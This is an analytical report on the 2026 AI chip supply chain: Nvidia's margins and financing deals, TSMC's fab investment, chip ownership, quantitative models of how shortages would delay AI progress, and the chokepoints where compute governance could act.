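Nvidia reported its latest results on 17 November 2026. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centre products. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%. Operating income, which also subtracts research, salaries and other operating expenses, was $77.5 billion.

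A margin of 74.8% means that Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to produce. Suppliers are starting to take a larger share of that revenue. For the next quarter, Nvidia expects revenue to rise 12% to $130 billion and its margin to fall to 71–72%, which implies that its costs will rise 27% to around $37 billion. More expensive memory is probably one reason, and the new Rubin systems may be another. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

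Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over on an interim basis. Five days later, Kress told investors that Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

### Whether Nvidia's markup slows AI

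A monopolist normally restricts output, because to sell more it has to accept a lower price on every unit. Nvidia's dominance is likely to slow AI in this way only if the company could get more chips made.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose each chip costs $10,000 to make, and the price at which buyers will take Q million chips in a quarter is

price = $100,000 − $10,000 × Q.

With unlimited components, competing sellers would push the price down to cost and sell 9 million chips. A monopolist would sell half as many, 4.5 million at $55,000 each, because that maximizes its profit, which in billions of dollars is (90 − 10Q) × Q, where Q is the number of chips sold in millions.

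The result changes when components are scarce:

| Seller | Components for 2.5 million chips | Components for 6 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 2.5 million at $75,000 | 6 million at $40,000 |
| One monopolist | 2.5 million at $75,000 | 4.5 million at $55,000 |

If there are only enough components for 2.5 million chips, the monopolist sells all 2.5 million, as competing designers would, and at the same price, so buyers would gain little from competition. Competing designers would bid against each other for memory and wafers, and the component makers would get most of the profit that the monopolist would have kept.

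Nvidia seems to charge less than customers would pay, since they are still queuing for its chips. It could charge even less without changing the number of chips. If it had accepted a 50% margin in the latest quarter, its customers would have paid about $58 billion for the same goods instead of $116 billion. They could have spent the roughly $57 billion saved on buildings, power or researchers, which might have sped up AI a little. The component makers had no more parts to sell, so the money could not have bought more AI chips that quarter.

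The argument fails if component supply grows faster than demand. In the example, a monopolist with enough components for 6 million chips would make only 4.5 million. But if buyers wanted twice as many chips at every price, its most profitable output would rise to 9 million, and components would again limit production.

Nvidia shows little sign of holding chips back now. Its inventory rose by 48% between January and July 2026, from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose by 41%. It has also promised suppliers $390 billion, which it would have little reason to do if it were restricting its output. Withholding chips is less attractive too because Google and Amazon could buy the components that Nvidia left unused.

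The argument is also weaker for components with a soft limit. If AI chip designers can win 3 nm wafers from phone makers, the number of wafers available for AI chips isn't fixed, and a firm that wanted to keep chip prices high might bid for fewer of them. At present, though, Nvidia's margin probably encourages it to bid for more, because each extra Rubin chip is so profitable that Nvidia can afford to pay far more for a wafer than a phone maker can.

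Over several years, the markup could slow AI by weakening the incentive to build factories. The shortage raised Nvidia's profits, but TSMC decides how many factories to build, and it got much less of the money. The four main designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025. Logic dies and packaging made up about 28% of component costs at the end of the year, which suggests that roughly $15 billion went to TSMC. Nvidia alone had revenue of $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

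### TSMC's caution about new fabs

TSMC's annual investment fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to $30.4 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. Because a fab takes years to build and equip, that spending helped determine how many wafers TSMC could make in 2026.

TSMC's caution about adding fab capacity looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. Sales of phones and PCs had slumped, which left some of its lines idle. Even in 2025, packaging and memory were scarcer than logic wafers, and TSMC did expand its packaging capacity. Its caution began to limit the supply of AI chips only after the leading designs moved to 3 nm.

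A simple calculation shows how TSMC can be prudent and still build less than the AI industry needs. Suppose a new $20 billion fab would bring TSMC a net gain of $15 billion if demand holds up and a net loss of $10 billion if it doesn't. With p as the probability that demand holds up, the fab is worth building when

15p > 10(1 − p),

or when p is above 40%. Now suppose the gain would be $60 billion if it also included the profits of chip designers and cloud companies. The industry as a whole would want the fab whenever p was above 14%. Between 14% and 40%, TSMC would turn down a project that would benefit the industry, because it would bear all of the loss and receive only a quarter of the gain.

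Customers can close this gap by taking on some of the risk. If they agreed to cover the whole $10 billion loss, TSMC would have no financial reason to refuse. Nvidia's commitments work partly this way, although a fab can run for decades and few purchase agreements last nearly that long. A higher wafer price would also help by increasing TSMC's share of the gain.

TSMC has become bolder in its spending. Its budget for 2026 is about twice what it spent in 2024, and analysts expect a further rise of roughly 20% in 2027. According to Kerravala, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year. Nvidia can grow faster than TSMC's spending by selling more expensive systems and taking capacity from phone makers, but both of these have limits. TSMC therefore still seems to be planning for less AI demand than its largest AI customer expects.

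Higher spending would not relieve the shortage soon, because a fab that TSMC approved today would probably not produce much before 2029. If TSMC is being too cautious about expanding, most of the harm will therefore come at the end of the decade. Its caution will have saved it from paying for many idle fabs if AI demand falls.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, measured in H100-equivalents, and leaves out some owners. The other 29% belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers that buy their own chips, Chinese firms, governments and others.

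The hyperscalers have an advantage in a shortage because they can pay for large orders years ahead from their own cash and already have data centres and power contracts. Google and Amazon can also bypass Nvidia by ordering chips of their own design from TSMC.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, which must divide their chips among their own products, their own AI research and their cloud customers. An AI developer can therefore run short even when the company it rents from has plenty of chips. The concentration of chip ownership has a practical advantage for a government, because five American companies could report on most of the world's AI chips.

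Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to where its chips end up. One direct customer provided 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but direct customers include server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies. Nvidia also sorts its sales by where each direct customer has its headquarters, and customers based in China and Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products that quarter. Yet shipments of its older Hopper chips to China brought in less than 1% of data centre revenue. The $7.9 billion can include PC and graphics products, as well as goods that a Chinese company ordered for use in another country.

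### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia also influences who gets chips by helping some customers pay for them. By July 2026 it held $99 billion in equity investments and had agreed to invest another $25 billion, including in AI developers and in firms that finance data centres. It had also promised to rent up to $36 billion of computing power from smaller AI clouds. These agreements typically last six years. The cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia pays for any capacity that nobody else rents.

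The largest arrangement is a set of guarantees for a data centre campus in Ohio, which SB Energy is building for OpenAI. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover part of its lease and power payments, up to $105 billion in total. In return, the site will host Nvidia systems almost exclusively. It will supply 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment, enough for around two million chips at 2 kilowatts each. Nvidia expects the first phase to open in its 2029 fiscal year.

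Critics call such deals circular. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia gets the $10 billion back as revenue and keeps a stake in the developer, while the chips cost it only about $2.5 billion. But no money has come from outside the deal. If the developer then fails, Nvidia loses both the value of its stake and a customer. In *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Peddie describes Nvidia as shifting from a technology company to a finance company and warns of its growing exposure to its partners' debts.

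Nvidia says it makes these deals because AI developers and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand but lack the credit rating to sign long leases or borrow cheaply. It expects large cloud companies to keep arranging their own sites. The Ohio guarantees cover only part of the cost of the campus. They shrink as OpenAI makes its payments and end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

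The shortage is a better defence. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, Nvidia's investment changed who received them but created no extra sales. This defence will weaken as supply catches up. The Ohio site will not begin to open until around 2028, and by then Nvidia may need the demand it is now helping to finance.

Nvidia's investments in other companies are large but don't fund most of its sales. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all that money had come back as chip orders, it would have paid for 24% of sales. The actual share is probably lower, since some of those companies buy few chips or none. Hyperscalers, which mostly pay with their own money, bought more than half of Nvidia's data centre products in the latest quarter. But part of their demand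 comes from renting chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so hyperscalers and AI developers could cut back at the same time.

Investment can also help Nvidia win customers from its rivals. Anthropic had relied on Google's and Amazon's chips until November 2025, when Nvidia announced a partnership in which it would invest in Anthropic and Anthropic would adopt an initial gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

### Competition from TPUs, Trainium and AMD

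Nvidia's main rivals by total computing power are Google, with its TPUs, and Amazon, with its Trainium chips. AMD is a smaller competitor, even though its individual chips are about as fast as Nvidia's. The table compares four chips that were on sale at the start of 2026, using the makers' specifications. The last column shows each chip's memory divided by its computing power.

| Chip | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | HBM per chip | HBM per H100-equivalent |
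|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 115 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 288 GB | 115 GB |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 192 GB | 83 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 144 GB | 111 GB |

The TPU gets the most computing power from each gigabyte of HBM. The HBM available in the last quarter of 2025 would have been enough for about 2.5 million B300s (6.3 million H100-equivalents) or 3.75 million TPUs (8.6 million H100-equivalents, or 38% more). But if each TPU needed as much packaging as a B300, TSMC could have packaged only about 3 million TPUs, and the gain in computing power would have been about 10%. A chip with less memory may also be slower at running large models, because moving the data often takes longer than the arithmetic.

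Nvidia's rivals can raise total computing power somewhat if their chips use the scarcest component more efficiently, but their larger effect is to weaken Nvidia's bargaining position. Google and Amazon can meet part of their own needs with their own chips, and an AI developer that has adapted its software to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium can threaten to buy less from Nvidia. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes switching expensive, but for a customer that spends billions on chips, even a modest discount can cover the cost of the engineers who adapt the software.

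None of this reduces the industry's dependence on TSMC, which makes the logic dies for all four chips in the table. If Google gained market share from Nvidia, TSMC would make more wafers for Google and fewer for Nvidia. Its position might even improve, since several large customers would bid for the same production lines instead of one dominating its AI orders. The industry's dependence on TSMC would end only if Samsung, Intel or another foundry could make large AI dies at a competitive yield.

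## Estimating how far a chip shortage slows AI

How far a chip shortage slows AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from chips. Developers also improve their algorithms, the methods they use to train and run models, so each year they get more out of the same hardware. *Effective compute* combines the two:

effective compute = chips × algorithmic efficiency.

"Chips" here means total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

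### From fewer chips to a delay

Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly its recent rate, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, which is an assumption. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year. If the world had half as many chips as it otherwise would, developers would reach every level of effective compute later by

delay = ln 2 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 0.34 years,

or about four months. A quarter as many chips would cost eight months, and a tenth as many about 14 months.

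If the number of chips stopped growing, progress would come only from better algorithms and would slow to about 55% of its former speed (ln 3 ÷ ln 7.5). The calculation uses logarithms because multiplying effective compute by a given factor brings roughly the same gain in ability each time.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than chip sales. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates it at about 3.5-fold a year, which agrees with earlier work. The table shows how the estimated slowdown changes with this and other figures. The 3.3-fold rate for chips is Epoch AI's older estimate, which covers the years since 2022.

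| Chips, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Delay if chips halve | Pace if chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5.2 months | 43% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold (assumed above) | 4.1 months | 55% |
| 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.8 months | 58% |
| 3.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.4 months | 51% |
| 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 2.6 months | 72% |

Replacing the assumed rate with the published one barely changes the result, and even a large error in the rate changes the delay by only a month or two. But every row assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if chips were scarce, and that assumption matters much more.

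### Stock and flow

The four-month figure applies to a world with half as many chips at every later date. Few real events would halve the number of chips at once. A fab fire, a memory shortage or a production ban reduces the flow of new chips, while the installed stock (the chips already in use) keeps running.

If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, last year's stock was 40% of today's, so 60% of today's stock is less than a year old. The coming year's production would add 1.5 times today's stock. In the table, today's stock is 1 and algorithms improve 3-fold a year regardless of chip supply.

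| Change | Stock after 1 year | Delay by then | Stock after 2 years | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | None | 6.25 | None |
| Factories make half of what they planned | 1.75 | 2.1 months | 3.6 | 3.2 months |
| Factories make nothing | 1 | 5.5 months | 1 | 10.9 months |
| Owners scrap half of today's chips, factories produce as planned | 2 | 1.3 months | 5.75 | 0.5 months |

Halving chip production causes little delay at first. The delay approaches four months only as new chips come to make up nearly all of the stock. Scrapping half of today's chips causes a four-month delay immediately, but later production soon far exceeds the number scrapped.

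How long a temporary halt in chip production delays AI depends largely on whether factories keep expanding during it. Suppose production stops for a year. If TSMC and the memory makers keep building plants and then return to their original production schedule, the delay shrinks from five and a half months to less than two within another year. If they stop expanding too, chip production stays a year behind schedule and the delay remains five and a half months.

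A halt in chip sales would also take time to affect data centres, because they would still be installing chips they had already bought. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running by then, and installing the rest would have increased the computing power in operation by a quarter even if sales had stopped that day. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the increase would have been two thirds.

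Worn-out chips would reduce computing power mainly after the third year of a halt in supply. If every chip lasted five years, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would lose 16% of its computing power by the end of the third year, 40% by the end of the fourth and all of it by the end of the fifth.

### How fast computing power is growing

The 2.5-fold growth rate used so far comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), which estimates growth in the computing power sold each quarter since 2024. The rate was roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by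 the end of July.

The older 3.3-fold estimate is higher partly because it includes the surge of 2023. The stock also roughly tripled in 2025, faster than one would expect from the current flow. The stock's growth slows some time after the flow does, and by mid-2026 that growth had fallen to 2.6-fold a year.

That last figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (inference is the running of finished models). Li also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the same year, almost twice as much as computing power.

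The two rates differ because H100-equivalents count only arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. An agent's record can become so long that the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and faster memory can then help more than faster arithmetic. A large model also has to be spread over many chips, so the connections between them matter too. Li's measure, the Inference Performance Index, includes memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

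Both have improved quickly. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Nvidia's newer racks also let 72 GPUs work almost as one machine, which suits large models.

A halt to chip production would therefore slow the growth of inference more than the growth of raw computing power. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, 78% of the world's capacity to run agents comes from hardware less than a year old, compared with about 62% of its raw computing power.

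### Why the leading labs can outgrow the supply

World averages are a poor guide to the most advanced models, because the few labs that train them can increase their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half when xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta are included.

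OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year.

A shortage would take time to slow these labs. Suppose two labs together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. After five years, they would need about 80% of the total. If a shortage cut the world's growth to a doubling each year, they could still quadruple their own for a little over two years before they needed all of it. In practice, they would have trouble getting more before then, since Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and want much of it for themselves.

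The labs are already taking computing capacity from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Hourly rents for GPUs rose by about 30%. In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage of inference capacity to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Users and smaller developers would thus feel much of the early effect of a chip shortage, while the most advanced models might show little sign of it.

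Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, growth in their computing power has to slow towards the growth rate of the total stock. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the industry's investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up growth across the whole economy. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, because a constant budget still buys more and better chips each year.

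### Algorithms also need chips

The 55% figure for a frozen stock assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate. But they find them largely by running experiments, which use the same stock of chips.

Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite assumption to its limit. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. After a while the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast, and if it stops growing, algorithmic progress fades away.

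This more than doubles the cost of losing half the world's chips. Algorithms would fall behind along with the hardware, and the delay would grow to the time that the stock takes to double:

delay = ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months.

The algorithmic rate drops out of the formula because everything now follows the chips.

A freeze would also slow progress more. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of improvement (λ = 1), and keep the 2.5-fold and 3-fold growth rates from before. After t years of a freeze, algorithmic efficiency would have grown by a factor of about (1 + t ln 2.5)^1.2.

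| Length of freeze | Algorithmic gain, independent of chips | Algorithmic gain, fixed experiments | Average pace, independent of chips | Average pace, fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 2.2-fold | 55% | 39% |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 3.5-fold | 55% | 31% |
| 3 years | 27-fold | 4.9-fold | 55% | 26% |

Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research group METR found that the horizon for 50% success on software tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper combines this trend with OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On these assumptions, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years,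 because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the amount of training compute varies. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently Llama's makers had used their compute. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test the claim that experiments set the pace of algorithmic progress, which remains an assumption. Historical data are of little use for testing that claim, because the number of AI researchers has grown along with the supply of chips, and either could have driven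 the improvement.

The model's strict proportionality would fail if progress sped up without faster growth in the supply of chips. Growth in computing power has not accelerated since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If progress has accelerated, either the labs have shifted a great deal of compute into research or something other than chips is driving the acceleration, and the obvious candidate is AI itself.

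### Whether AI researchers would escape the limit

AI now does a large part of the work of AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments. Some researchers think this will let progress continue, or even accelerate, without more chips. Others expect AI systems doing research to run out of compute just as human researchers would.

Forethought, a research organisation, has made the case that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far better systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It calls this a software intelligence explosion and examines two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation takes months. It responds that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers could do more of them on the same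 chips.

The disagreement is partly about how well labour can substitute for compute. A simple equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the pace of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

Halving R&D compute slows progress by 27%, and a 1.8-fold increase in labour, which includes both people and AI, makes up for it. Doubling the pace with labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. Thomas Kwa reached the same figure in a July 2026 note from METR, guessing that AI would double the overall speed of research at Anthropic once it had made individual researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

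In Greenblatt's equation, enough labour can overcome any shortage of chips. Sceptics doubt this, on the grounds that nobody knows which ideas work until someone has run the experiments. Economists would express their view with a different equation:

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, holding one input fixed limits how far adding the other can raise the pace. If both inputs start at 1 and labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the pace can only double when ρ is −1, but it can rise 32-fold when ρ is −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that economists' estimates from other fields make labour and compute look less interchangeable than they are in AI research. It concludes that there is a good chance that compute would not slow such an explosion until its late stages. The disagreement is about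 the value of ρ, which nobody has measured for AI research at the level of effort in question.

AI could also ease a shortage by choosing experiments better. If it learned twice as much as human experts from the same compute, a lab could lose half its experimental compute and still learn as much as its human researchers would with all of it. It is unclear how far this can go. Even with a perfect choice of experiments, researchers would still have to run some, including very large training runs for questions that arise only at that scale.

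The best evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

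The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence most relevant to chips.

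Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much AI contributed to the speed-up. When a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, which he thinks favours rules that restrict R&D compute. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a lab can expand its experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

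A shortage would have different effects under the two accounts. If the doubled pace came entirely from better algorithms that needed no extra chips, effective compute would be growing about 56-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold, and halving the chip stock would delay progress by only two months. If much of the acceleration came from added experiments, a shortage would reverse part of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the assumption that compute keeps pace or doesn't matter.

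METR's findings cannot show which is right, because Anthropic's supply of compute was growing fast. Its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No lab has yet tried to sustain the acceleration with a fixed supply of chips.

Automating AI research could make its pace more sensitive to chip supply, because the AI systems doing the research would also need chips to run. When people do the research, halving the number of chips doesn't reduce the workforce, and Greenblatt's equation gives a 27% slower pace. If AI did all the research on the same chips used for experiments, halving them would halve both the labour and the experiments, and the pace would fall by 50%. However, more efficient models would let a lab run more AI researchers on each chip.

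In a chip shortage, AI labour may be easier for a lab to protect than experiments. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. A lab needs only a small fraction of that number for its research, and labs are already giving their researchers more agents. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. But a larger AI workforce would have more ideas to test, so it would need more experiments. A chip limit would therefore probably slow AI-driven research mainly by restricting experiments, though a lab could partly compensate by choosing them better.

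### Common errors

Many estimates treat training and inference compute as one quantity. But a lab might use 60 of its 100 chips to serve users and 40 for research and training. If it loses 50 chips and shares the loss evenly, its research compute falls by half. If it keeps all 40 research chips, it has only 10 left to serve users and loses most of its revenue. The effect of a shortage on research therefore depends on how long the lab can afford to lose that revenue. Whitfill and colleagues leave inference out of their figures for OpenAI's compute, so their growth rates can't be applied to the world's total stock without an adjustment.

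Counting chips instead of computing power can miss much of the growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Spending is also an unreliable substitute, because it grows much more slowly than computing power. The hyperscalers have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these rates imply that computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI allows for two- to threefold growth.

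Falling prices for AI use can lead to the opposite mistake. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and from smaller models that imitate larger ones. Using even the 9-fold figure as the rate of algorithmic progress would imply that AI could keep 71% of its pace without any new chips, but those savings may do little to advance the most capable models.

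Unlike a fixed delay, a lasting slowdown postpones distant milestones more than near ones. Under the simplest assumptions, having half as many chips at every date would postpone each milestone by the same four months. A freeze that cut the pace of progress to 55% of what it would otherwise be would postpone a milestone one year away by ten months, and one five years away by more than four years.

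## Choosing where in the supply chain to act

A government that wanted to slow or steer AI could try to control data, algorithms, researchers, finished models or computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for choosing computing power. It rests on five premises:

- Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute.
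- Outsiders can detect large groups of chips.
- Whoever holds a chip can deny its use to others.
- Regulators can count chips and measure their performance.
- Few firms can make them.

The case for acting on chips is that they are easier to control than algorithms. A chip is a physical object, and one user's computing time on it isn't available to anyone else. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in its attempts to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

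Controlling chips also makes it possible to act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a copy can run on just a few. A regulator could plausibly monitor every site with 100,000 chips, but not every site with eight.

### Testing the premises

The need for compute is clearest at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years at the low rate, or about 28 in two years at the high rate. Control over chips can therefore limit who builds the most advanced models for much longer than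 it can limit who reaches today's level. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that dangerous systems may need little compute. Ukraine's military uses small models on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Sastry and colleagues accept this and limit their case to large, general models. Chip controls are thus a poor way to keep targeting software from an army. Gupta and Reddie also point to DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, strong Chinese models trained on GPUs that complied with US export rules. Those GPUs were still powerful AI chips, so the two models are better evidence of where the United States set its export limits than of whether compute matters.

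Another challenge is that some models improve their answers by computing for longer, which makes training compute a weaker guide to ability. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim argues that this approach is used alongside large-scale training, and that more computation per user raises the total compute needed. If he is right, the change weakens rules that count only training compute but strengthens the case for controlling chips.

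Detection works well for the largest sites. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of over 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A cluster of 400 chips needs less than one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip-usage data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. False alarms could be common even without disguise. If 50 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag about 48 jobs that are training and 48 jobs that aren't.

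Denying access to a chip is simple before it is sold or while it is rented, but a seller normally loses control once the chip has shipped. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites widespread smuggling as one reason chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Sanders, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says the controls still make AI development much more expensive for China. Both can be right, since controls can raise a rival's costs despite some smuggling, but a plan to prevent every large training run could tolerate far less of it.

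Chips are easiest to count as they leave the factory. Measuring their use is harder. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also leaves out memory and networking.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated supply is at each step using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, CoWoS packaging 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410. With revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026, the HBM score falls to about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 suppliers of equal size.

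The index can mislead a government looking for leverage because it counts firms, not the governments with authority over them. The cloud market has a low score, but its three largest companies are all under US jurisdiction. A single company makes EUV machines, but the US and Dutch governments both influence where it sells them.

### Seven points of control

The table splits equipment into two rows because EUV machines differ so much from the rest. "Delay" means the time until fewer chips are running. The delays are rough estimates based on how long production and installation take, and stockpiles would lengthen them. The United States appears in most rows partly because its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US licensing to foreign products made with American technology.

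| Point | Suppliers | Governments with authority | Delay | Harm to ordinary users | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | Netherlands, US; Germany for key parts | 2–4 years | High if global: phones and PCs need them | Very hard |
| Other chipmaking equipment | 5 firms with 70% | US, Japan, Netherlands | 1–4 years | High if global: affects most chips | Varies by tool |
| HBM | 3 | South Korea, US | 5–8 months | Low: nearly all goes to AI | Hard |
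| Foundry service and packaging | TSMC, few rivals | Taiwan, US, South Korea | 6–12 months | Low if limited to AI designs | Hard |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, several rivals | Mainly US | 3–6 months | Low, apart from dearer AI services | Moderate |
| Servers | Many | Taiwan, US, countries with assembly plants | 1–3 months | Low to moderate | Easy |
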